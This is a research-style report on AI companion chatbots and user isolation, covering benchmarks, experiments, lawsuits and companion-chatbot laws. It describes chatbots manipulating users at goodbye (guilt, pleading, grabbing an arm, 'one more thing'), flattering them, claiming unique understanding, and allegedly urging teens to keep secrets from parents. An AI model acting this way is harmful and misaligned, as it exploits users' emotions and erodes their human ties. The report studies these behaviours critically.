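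*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a third case, a socially anxious 19-year-old man who had already withdrawn from people when he was referred to a psychosis clinic. Over the following weeks, he went from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His case could therefore involve both selection and displacement.

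Sometimes the other person ends the relationship. A journalist told KQED about a man who claimed to have learned astonishing secrets and made his estranged wife turn off her phone in case someone was spying on them. She then cut off contact. The mother who disowned the German convert also ended a relationship, but she was rejecting a religion, while this woman could no longer reason with her husband.

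### Telling role-play, alternation, conversion and psychosis apart

All four can produce the same message, such as "my companion is alive and chose me". In role-play, the person can step outside the story, as the member with two rings did when describing the wedding. Someone who has long believed in spirits and decides that one speaks through ChatGPT is sincere, but the change is alternation because it builds on an existing belief.

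A person with no such background who came to explain the world through the chatbot's message would be a convert. Converts can still hold down a job and argue their case, whereas in psychosis the belief is usually part of a wider breakdown that may include sleeplessness, confusion or hearing voices. A shared religion can also give a convert's beliefs some stability, while a delusion is often peculiar to one person.

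A person's reaction to contrary evidence can help distinguish a delusion from a conversion. CivAI reports that one spiralist had believed for six months that an AI might be conscious. Then a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disputed the claims, the original chatbot's story fell apart, and the user gave up the belief. A clinical delusion would probably have survived, so this may have been a short-lived conversion, or an open question that the user had taken very seriously.

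To identify a conversion confidently, a researcher needs to know what the person believed before their first conversation with the AI companion, preferably from an old diary or a friend. Forum posts rarely include that information. Chat logs can, if they go back far enough, but the people who donate them have mostly come to see the experience as harmful. They are describing their conversion after leaving, as did the former members of religious movements who condemned their old groups.

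### When a companion disappears

Users' reactions when a company withdraws a companion are evidence of how attached they were, since a similar product should satisfy people who had only a habit. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarizes Jaime Banks's research on the closure of the Soulmate app, after which some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service and others mourned a death. Users tended to move the companion if they thought it was portable and to grieve if they felt it belonged to that one app. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, many users also felt that their companion had died, although the app was still running.

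The largest test involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, restored for paying users within days of an outcry, and retired from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Lai studied 1,482 protest posts on X from the first nine days. Only about 27% expressed a bond with the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, with some overlap. The posts came from just 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the switch to GPT-5 had no reason to write a protest post.

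But the protest lasted. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Wu collected 61,846 original posts under the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. By the second removal, a petition had 20,500 signatures, according to Mashable's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, and the AI relationships community is heartbroken* (2026). One user tried to move a companion named Avery to a newer model, found that "he wasn't even there", and canceled the subscription. Futurism's *Not Ready to Say Goodbye* reports that thousands of others joined an invitation-only forum for admirers of the old model.

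Members of the Reddit community prepared to move their companions to another model by saving important conversations and asking the companions to describe their own style, so that they could paste the description into the new model. Some said that this worked, while others compared the result to bereavement. After GPT-4o was first removed, users needed a subscription to access it. One member who could not afford the subscription applied for a job with 13-hour shifts to "get my baby back", which suggests how hard it can be for a user to leave a chatbot.

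About half of the spiralist accounts that Lopez was tracking stopped posting about the Spiral after the first removal. Posts fell sharply again after the second, according to TechRepublic, but about half of the accounts she had originally recorded were still devoted to the subject. Those users kept the belief after the model that had usually started it was removed. The owners of the accounts that stopped may have changed their minds, lost interest or moved somewhere more private.

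Nobody seems to have counted how many users turned back to people after losing GPT-4o. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, ordinary ChatGPT users had more face-to-face contact with others when they gave up all AI for two weeks. But people who lost GPT-4o still had its successor in the same app and a dozen rival services, so they could look for a new AI companion instead of human company.

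## What deployed chatbots say and do about users' other relationships

Moon's followers had reasons to keep a newcomer from leaving and to help them explain away a relative's objections. A chatbot has no movement to recruit for, but its replies could still make it harder for a user to end a conversation or easier to dismiss a relative. Researchers can check whether they do by reading the replies.

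### When a user says goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots or just close the app. In logs from two chatbots and an earlier experiment, about 12% to 23% of conversations included a farewell, and the share sometimes exceeded half among the longest conversations.

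They then tested six apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai offer companions or characters to talk to, while Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. No real users took part at this stage, although the paper calls its 1,200 farewells real. GPT-4o wrote the user's half of a short chat, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, starting a new account or a fresh conversation each time, and two of the researchers read every reply for signs of emotional manipulation.

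"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" found manipulative tactics in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to users who said goodbye, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The study found none in Flourish's replies.

The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In about a fifth, the chatbot implied that being left would hurt it ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), and in another fifth it pressed the user for an answer. Some replies offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the character had supposedly just taken. In 13% the character described holding the user back, for instance by grabbing an arm, and in 3% it ignored the user's goodbye. A few replies combined tactics.

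The audit tested only new chats of four exchanges each, so it can't show how a companion answers someone who has talked to it for a year. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also picked popular characters at random. Many people use such characters for role-play, and a user who has chosen a possessive character may expect it to protest.

None of the six tactics involves mentioning the user's family or friends. The stock goodbyes didn't include a reason for leaving, so the chatbots had none to comment on. Researchers could learn more about isolation by repeating the audit with a user who says they are leaving to have dinner with their sister.

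De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then sent a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five lines modeled on the apps' tactics, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

After the neutral farewell, users stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After the other four lines, they stayed for 42 to 63 seconds.

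People spent much of that extra time trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were going. Many were polite. After Jessie had pleaded repeatedly, one participant replied, "You take care of yourself too".

Curiosity explained why the promise of one more thing worked so well. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five lines, often to tell the chatbot off, but it did not make them stay longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. The guilt result is some evidence against De Freitas's later theory that companions hold users by appealing to their impulse to care for others. He could fairly answer that people don't feel responsible for a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago, and he predicts that such appeals will work better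 on users who are already attached. In a third experiment, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but neither is long enough to test his prediction.

Some of the tactics could drive users away. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one goodbye and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after "Please don't leave, I need you!" and 74 after the character grabbed the user's arm. It was only 43 after the promise of one more thing, the tactic that kept people longest, although people still found that line more manipulative than the neutral one. A company could therefore use its most effective tactic without driving users away.

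An extra delay of 82 seconds at one goodbye a day adds up to about eight hours a year, which is unlikely to end a friendship. The total would be larger if delayed goodbyes often led to another hour of conversation, but the experiment's ten-minute limit made that impossible to observe.

### Matching the user's mood

Recruits to Moon's group often described an instant rapport with a member. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, looked for something similar in chat screenshots that people posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums for apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. They used an image-reading model to transcribe the screenshots, with about 90% accuracy, and kept 17,822 conversations in which the user expressed at least one strong emotion. A typical conversation had six turns. Another program scored each message for eight emotions, including anger, sadness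 and love.

When users expressed one of the eight emotions, chatbots tended to express the same one in reply. When a user suddenly became very sad, for example, the next reply was sadder than that chatbot's average for the conversation, and its sadness rose more than its other emotions did. But over whole conversations, the chatbots expressed more love and optimism than the users and less anger and disgust. Their replies also became more optimistic when a user was sad, as a friend's might when consoling someone.

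The matching was statistically clear but modest (0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1). Chu and colleagues also compared real conversations with artificial ones that paired a user from one chat with a chatbot from another. Emotions tracked each other much more closely in the real pairs, which shows that the chatbots were responding to the person they were talking to. But the same would be true of almost any two people discussing the same subject. The study didn't include conversations between friends for comparison, so it can't show whether chatbots mirror emotions unusually well.

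Psychologists have found that people feel closer to someone whose emotions change along with their own, so mirroring could help explain how users become attached. Chu and colleagues did not ask users whether they felt closer. Mirroring could plausibly affect users' other relationships too, though the study did not examine this. A friend who hears about an argument may ask what the other person said, whereas a reply that only matches the user's hurt gives them no reason to think about the other side.

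The chatbots rarely objected to what users wrote. They played along in 60% to 70% of replies to sexual or violent messages and in 45% of replies to harassment. Direct refusals and deflections made up less than 10% of replies, though polite refusals rose to 12% when the subject was self-harm. These percentages are rough, because the labels from the program that sorted the replies matched those of human readers only 61% of the time.

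People also tend to post the strangest or most dramatic part of a chat, and much of this material was role-play. The models used in these chats date from 2022 and 2023, and companies have replaced them several times since.

### Do newer models point users to other people?

Benchmarks allow comparisons between models that screenshots don't, because every model gets the same tests. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts based on users' accounts and psychological theory, and sorts the answers by whether they reinforce companionship, keep a boundary or do neither. Reinforcing answers were more common in all four models tested (Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4), which newer models have since surpassed.

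In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, some released as late as September 2026. They wrote rules for chatbots after taking advice from psychologists and user-safety staff at AI companies. Under one rule, a model should not present itself as a source of comfort or a substitute for people when a user is distressed or has trouble in a relationship. Other rules prohibit flattery, invented life stories and attempts to prolong a conversation beyond what the user wants.

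Huang and colleagues tested these rules with 322 real opening messages to ChatGPT and 647 that language models had rewritten from such messages. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 presented itself as the one person who understood the user's work, while Grok 4.7 replied that it does not experience things as a person would.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations to test ten models on 809 helpful or harmful behaviors. One language model played a teenager or an adult for up to six turns, and another judged whether the model under test had shown a particular behavior.

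The table compares models from five companies. Lower figures are better in the two middle columns, and higher figures are better in the last. The last column covers everything the benchmark counts as social, including legal advice and discrimination as well as relationships.

| Company | Huang and colleagues: rules broken by an older model | Huang and colleagues: rules broken by a newer model | Archiwaranguprok and colleagues: social harms avoided |
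|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3, 67.3% | Grok 4.7, 13.8% | Grok 4.6, 63.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, about 40% | GPT-6 Astra, 19.2% | GPT-5.6 Terra, 71.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 30.8% | Claude Opus 5.5, 28.6% | Claude Sonnet 5, 72.5% |
| Google | Not listed | Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 34% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 52.9% |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | V4 Flash, around 60% | V4 Flash, 29.4% |

Newer models have replaced all those in the second column. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models than those in the third and fourth columns, so those results are slightly out of date.

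xAI's models improved most, from the worst result to the best in 19 months. Grok 4.7 came out after Huang and colleagues had published their test messages, which could have helped xAI prepare for them. But it also did best on 229 longer conversations that they had kept private, breaking 20.1% of the rules, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 24.0%. Models with higher general ability did not reliably do better, and giving a model more time to reason made no difference.

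Across all 26 models, replies broke the rule about replacing human relationships in 63% of the checks. This figure does not show how often chatbots do this in ordinary conversations, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led at least one older model to break a rule. The rule is also strict, so a reply that offered a lonely user some comfort and then suggested calling a friend might still break it.

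Archiwaranguprok and colleagues measured encouragement of isolation more directly. The ten models they tested avoided it in only 14 of 60 conversations (23.3%). In 56 of 60 conversations testing another behavior (93.3%), the models coached users to protect themselves and confide in people they trusted. Both samples are small, with only six conversations per model. The two results can both be right because the situations differed. A model might tell a frightened teenager to speak to an adult and still agree with an annoyed one that their friends aren't worth the trouble.

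In one conversation, a simulated user complained that their sister had responded to their stress at work with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first said that an AI doesn't understand people the way another person can. When the user kept comparing AI with people, the model described itself as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

Real users may not press as hard as the simulated ones did. Experts who reviewed a sample of the conversations thought the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of them. But this pressure may matter less than it appears to. In a small check, the models failed 39.8% of tests when the simulated user was told to push them and 35.9% when it was not, a difference that could easily be chance.

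Models claimed to understand the user uniquely, or undermined the user's other relationships, about seven percentage points more often with simulated teenagers than with adults. The differences between models were much larger. In the tests about relationships, the best model avoided harmful behavior 83.3% of the time and the worst 17.3%, which suggests that language models don't have to behave this way.

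These benchmarks leave out most of what makes a companion app different. Huang and colleagues sent their messages to models without any persona or other instructions, whereas an app adds a name, a temperament and a history. *CompanionBench* (2026) found that models designed for role-play ranked near the bottom of its test of emotional companionship, even though they were the most immersive. That test measures whether a model earns a user's trust over time and challenges them when appropriate, so it doesn't measure isolation directly.

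The two largest benchmarks are not fully independent of each other, because Nathanael Fast and Ravi Iyer worked on both. Some of the advice behind Huang and colleagues' rules came from lawyers involved in cases against chatbot companies. The benchmark and the lawsuits therefore partly share one view of what a chatbot should not do, though this doesn't make the rules wrong.

### What the lawsuits allege

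Families and prosecutors have made the most serious claims about what chatbots tell people. A.F.'s complaint against Character.AI alleges that a chatbot convinced her son that his family did not love him. Kentucky has also sued the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state alleges that Character.AI deliberately designed its chatbots to imitate a trusted and caring friend.

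Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18 in late 2025. *CompanionBench* also mentions a January 2026 agreement in principle to settle five lawsuits over harm to young people. When a case settles, no judge or jury decides whether its allegations are true.

The best-known private suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the complaint, he began using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. His family alleges that it contributed to his death. By this account, a parent who checked in the early weeks would have seen only schoolwork. Some members of the Reddit community for people with AI partners described a similar change, in which a practical tool gradually became a confidant.

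Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General (2026) filed the complaint on June 1 and also named chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the complaint cites Raine's death as an example of the danger to minors. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT encourages emotional dependence by acting as a friend or confidant, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

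On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that it can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, called ChatGPT a "fake friend" that harms people.

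Arizona's complaint, which bears most directly on isolation, alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends, as reported in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The users in earlier interviews who hid a companion had decided to do so themselves because they expected disapproval. A chatbot that recommended secrecy would play a more active part in neutralizing outside ties than most of Moon's followers did in Lofland and Stark's study.

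Fortune's report does not quote the messages behind this allegation. A complaint presents the most damaging passages from what may be thousands of messages, and the same chatbot may also have urged the teenager to talk to a parent. With the full logs, a reader could tell which kind of message was more common and whether the teenager acted on either.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It also said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole AI industry, not just one company, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. The states answer that the current version may be no safer. In October, Common Sense Media reported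 that some of its protections did not work as intended.

The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI are also pending, and British Columbia sued the company in September.

The states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws and accuse it of misleading the public about safety. A court could rule for them on that claim without deciding whether ChatGPT isolates people or how any teenager's friendships changed.

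### How ordinary features could isolate someone without intent

Greil and Rudy observed that converts lose touch with old friends even when nobody wants them to, because they no longer go to the places where they used to meet them. A chatbot could also isolate someone without anyone planning it, though in different ways.

The strongest evidence concerns sycophancy. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother is selfish because he forgot her birthday again. A sycophantic chatbot agrees, even though it has only her side of the story. She is then a little more certain she is right when she next talks to him, and a little less likely to ask a friend who might defend him. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues linked using a sycophantic chatbot, rather than a neutral one, to lower satisfaction with other people's company, but not to less time spent with them.

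Developers can produce this behavior without intending to, because training on people's preferences rewards whatever pleases someone at that moment. Huang and colleagues note that flattery, affection and claims of unique understanding reliably earn approval, so a model can learn to use them. The person who rates a reply sees only the conversation, so the rating can't reflect what happens afterward, such as the user deciding not to call her brother.

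Memory could make the effect build up. People often talk to a chatbot when they are upset, so most of what it stores about a user's brother may come from quarrels. The next time she mentions him, the reply is likely to treat him as a problem. A friend who had met him would also have their own impression of him. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Kirk and colleagues found that memory had almost no effect on attachment over a month, but attachment to a chatbot is different from opinions about a brother.

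A jealous persona looks more like deliberate isolation than any other feature, but often the user asked for it or the character's author wrote it in. De Freitas and colleagues' final experiment suggests that possessive lines drive many people away, which would limit the damage. But the users who stay might be those who take jealousy as proof of love, and they could be more willing to cancel plans to keep a companion happy. No study has followed users of jealous and easygoing companions to see whether their friendships develop differently.

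Unprompted messages can interrupt time with other people, such as a dinner. Huang and colleagues' rules warn against excessive notifications, but a benchmark that scores single replies can't test for them. The nearest evidence concerns what models write once a conversation has begun. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked 60 conversations for invitations from the model to continue or come back, and found them in 59. It is unknown whether such invitations change how people spend their time.

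Several of these features stem from the money that companies earn from engagement. The five apps that used manipulative farewells earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues suspect that this gives them a reason to discourage people from leaving. Their figures fit that idea only loosely. At the time, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, while Replika and Character.AI did not. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation, but Chai had the lowest of the five. Flourish had no advertisements or paid extras and never used manipulative farewells, but it also has a different purpose from the others and no cast of fictional characters.

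De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the farewells resulted from developers' instructions, from training a model to hold people's attention, or accidentally from other training. In a survey of 404 regular companion users cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity about chatbots, so prolonged use is not proof that users were pressured to stay.

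A company could also use a user's bond with a chatbot for purposes other than prolonging conversation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that a trusted companion might casually recommend a product, collect intimate information or promote an ideology. It describes a companion app on which some users had fallen in love with a chatbot, and the bot exploited the bond to sell services or gather personal data. Moon's missionaries also used friendship for a further purpose, but theirs was to spread a doctrine.

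## Design changes, laws and family contact that could interrupt isolation

A safeguard can succeed at one step of the process and do nothing about the others. A break reminder, for example, shortens contact with a chatbot, while a suggestion to call a sister addresses outside ties. Researchers seem to have run randomized tests of only three of the usual proposals: less flattery, less warmth and plainer goodbyes. Lawmakers have relied more on two others, disclosure and crisis referrals. All 12 state laws reviewed in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

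### Reminders and time limits

Break reminders target intensive interaction. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires one at least every three hours when the company knows that a user is a minor. Few people chat for that long. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged about two and a half hours in the whole month. A teenager who chats for two hours after school and two more at bedtime might not see a reminder, because the rule covers only "continuing" interactions. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that the law doesn't define how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour count. No trial seems to have tested whether the reminders get people to stop chatting.

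A time limit is harder to ignore. From July 2027, a newer California statute called Adam's Law will by default limit children's chatbot use to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent will be able to change the setting. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the limits count only time spent on one company's chatbots, so a 15-year-old who reaches the limit on one app could switch to another company's.

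The closest evidence on time limits comes from a trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which ChatGPT users saw more of other people after they stopped using AI altogether. Heavier daily users did not benefit more, so the trial gives little reason to expect that halving the hours of use would bring half the benefit.

Most people who become attached to a chatbot seem to remember that it is not human, judging by the former Soulmate users and the Reddit forum for people with AI partners. A notice reminding them of this is meant to weaken the attachment, but it assumes that people become attached because they forget what they are talking to.

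Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their February 2026 opinion paper. A man who talks to a companion because he has nobody else learns nothing from the reminder, and it draws his attention to his isolation. The two researchers also think people may confide more in something they know is artificial, even though these chats lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026).

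The best reply is that the notices serve a different group of users. Some people do come to believe that a chatbot is conscious, and a company shouldn't encourage that belief by staying silent. A notice may not change their minds, since they can decide that the companion is being forced to deny its true nature, but it could help people who are still unsure.

The evidence that reminders cause harm is also thin so far. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts. They want researchers to find the best wording and measure how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). They particularly caution against putting reminders inside a conversation, so a notice at the start might avoid much of the risk. A trial could compare the two placements in a few weeks.

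### Replies that leave room for other people

Developers can also make chatbots flatter users less. A user who has not just been told she is right has more reason to ask a friend, so outsiders' opinions should matter more to her. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, though, the benefit was slightly greater satisfaction with human company, and participants did not spend more time with other people.

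In Kirk and colleagues' trial, making the companion less warm weakened users' bond with it but made almost no difference to their social health. The result might differ for people who talk to a companion for hours a day instead of five or ten minutes.

Developers can also train a model not to present itself as the only one who understands the user, even when the user offers it that role. OpenAI has reported results on the related problem of emotional reliance. In the October 2025 document that estimated how many users were heavily attached to ChatGPT, the company said an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in this area by roughly 80% in recent traffic. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, OpenAI's automated graders rated 97% of the new model's behavior as compliant, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5.

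Experts who read difficult conversations for OpenAI found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o gave. The company wrote the standard, chose the conversations and built the automated graders, so outside tests are more convincing. On Huang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Astra broke about half as many rules as GPT-4o. Neither set of figures shows whether users spent more time with other people afterward.

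Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models sets out intended behavior rather than results. It allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing concern that the person has other good sources of support. It also allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Huang and colleagues' rules are stricter and treat it as a fault when a model presents itself as a source of comfort to someone in distress. Some of Claude's failures on their benchmark may therefore be replies that Anthropic would consider good.

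Prompts that encourage users to contact friends and family act most directly on outside relationships, and they may be the least studied safeguard. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' tests showed that current models can produce such prompts, but the users were simulated, so the tests could not show whether the prompts lead people to contact anyone. A trial could give half of a group of regular companion users a version that asks each week whom they have seen and suggests a specific person to contact. The users' friends could then report how often they had been in touch, which would be better evidence than the users' own estimates.

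Prompts to talk to loved ones could hurt the same people as notices that a chatbot isn't human. They are useless to someone who has no loved ones, and suggesting a local choir or a former colleague might do more good. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 users and described their relationships as moving from initiation through escalation to bonding. The researchers suggest that apps show users which stage they have reached and help them set healthy boundaries, but they didn't test either idea.

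Plain goodbyes from the companion have the clearest experimental support. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people left sooner when the companion simply said goodbye, but the study couldn't show what they did next.

Some laws would not cover the tactic that kept people longest in that experiment, which was promising to say one more thing. Oregon and Washington will bar chatbots from responding to a minor's goodbye with simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, but this promise works by making the user curious. Washington also prohibits statements designed to discourage breaks, which might cover it. China's rules seem to cover it more clearly, because a company must end the service promptly when the user asks to leave and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation.

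### Ending a companion gradually

When a company closes a companion service, a gradual ending could reduce the shock and give users time to find other support. Character.AI did something similar when it announced on October 29, 2025, that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. Many young people still posted on forums about their grief. The company doesn't seem to have published figures on whether these users then spent more time with friends, moved to other apps or lied about their age.

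Users protested both times OpenAI removed GPT-4o, although it gave notice the second time. The circumstances differed too much to judge the effect of notice by comparing the two. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants knew from the start that their access would end, but their sadness at parting still grew in the last week. Advance notice at least lets people say goodbye, as many of those participants chose to do.

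Advance notice can also give users time to move the companion to another model, as some members of the Reddit forum did. A gradual ending may therefore be kinder without reducing isolation, unless the company uses the time to help users find human companionship. No experiment seems to have compared gradual and sudden endings.

### What the law requires

Twelve states had passed laws on AI companions by September 2026, according to Tobey and colleagues. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York and California have since added stricter laws for minors. The table separates duties that could affect isolation from those that concern only disclosure, self-harm or general safety.

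| Law | Main duties start | Duties that bear on isolation | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | None | Notice that the chatbot is not human; crisis referral |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Break reminders for known minors | Disclosure; crisis referral; annual reports from July 2027 |
| China, Interim Measures | July 15, 2026 | No inducing dependence or damaging real relationships; unobstructed exit; notice of closure | AI labels; emergency intervention; safety assessments |
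| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | For minors: break reminders; no simulated dependence or guilt at goodbyes | Disclosure; crisis referral; annual reports |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | For minors: no promoting isolation, exclusive reliance or secrecy from parents; no guilt at goodbyes | Disclosure; crisis referral |
| New York, Article 48 | January 1, 2027 | For minors and users of unverified age: no encouraging secrecy or self-isolation; no flattery or claimed relationship | No promoting self-harm; no claims to be human |
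| California, Adam's Law | July 1, 2027 | For children: time limits; no encouraging emotional reliance or concealment | Crisis protocol; risk assessments; independent audits |

The two oldest American laws on AI companions do little about isolation. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces New York's first law, which requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and again every three hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation. California's SB 243 requires a similar notice to all users, but only when a reasonable person might otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. It also lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

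An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have barred chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final law includes neither ban. A companion could tell an adult every night that his family doesn't love him without breaking either SB 243 or New York's first law, as long as it gave the required notices and responded properly to talk of suicide.

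Washington's law addresses isolation most directly. The version the state House passed, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures against outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends". The word "designed" could matter in court, because training on people's preferences can produce isolating replies that no one planned. Colorado's law instead requires reasonable measures against responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports. Under draft rules from August 2026, its attorney general would consider how well a company tests for such responses and corrects them.

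New York's second law covers the widest range of chatbots. It applies to any generative AI with a text or voice interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, with narrow exceptions such as customer service. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of unsafe feature, including flattery, personal opinions and any suggestion of a personal relationship with the user. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the governor signed the bill on October 28 and that it takes effect on January 1. *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions a news report that gave the effective date as June 1, 2027, but the date in the bill is January 1.

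The same law bars a chatbot from using personal information that a minor shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. This would stop a chatbot from using months of complaints to build a case against a user's brother, but also from asking on Friday whether the user had called him, after they discussed doing so on Thursday. The rule may do little to weaken users' attachment to the chatbot, since memory barely affected it in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

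The sponsors of Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, say in *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Padilla) that it targets manipulative outputs that foster reliance and "promote isolation from friends and family". The final text bars chatbots from encouraging emotional reliance, claiming a special understanding of the child or discouraging the child from taking health and safety concerns to an adult. But its list of prohibited outputs doesn't mention isolation, so a chatbot that told a lonely girl her friends weren't worth the trouble might not violate it.

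Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties toward users known to be minors. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1. California therefore appears to be dropping its break reminders for minors six months before the new time limits begin.

China's rules go further for adults. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or design a service to replace real social interaction. When a user seems overly dependent, the company must remind them that the content is AI-generated and, after every two hours of continuous use, tell them how long they have been chatting. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members.

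Enforcing such broad rules will be difficult. An official who suspects that an AI companion has damaged a marriage would have to rule out the ordinary reasons marriages fail. The fines are also small for a large company. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone's health suffers, though authorities can order the company to stop providing the service.

The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the United States Congress, would completely ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell users of every age that they are not human. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved it on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026). The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider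 the bill's language too broad.

### What relatives and friends can do

Research on conversion suggests that people close to the user could matter more than any on-screen notice. Galanter's workshop guests were less likely to join if they had ties outside the group, and the newly married student who gave up Moon's group had a wife who was present, knew about the group and opposed it. A relative who stays in touch but doesn't know about the new commitment can't have the same influence.

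Lawsuits by victims made forced deprogramming too risky in the United States. In 1995 a federal jury awarded nearly $5 million to Jason Scott, a young Pentecostal whose mother had hired deprogrammers. The award helped bankrupt the Cult Awareness Network, whose volunteer had referred her to the deprogrammers. Scott had escaped by pretending they had changed his mind. The recruits Balch studied learned to act like converts within a day, and a captive has an even better reason to pretend he has given up his beliefs.

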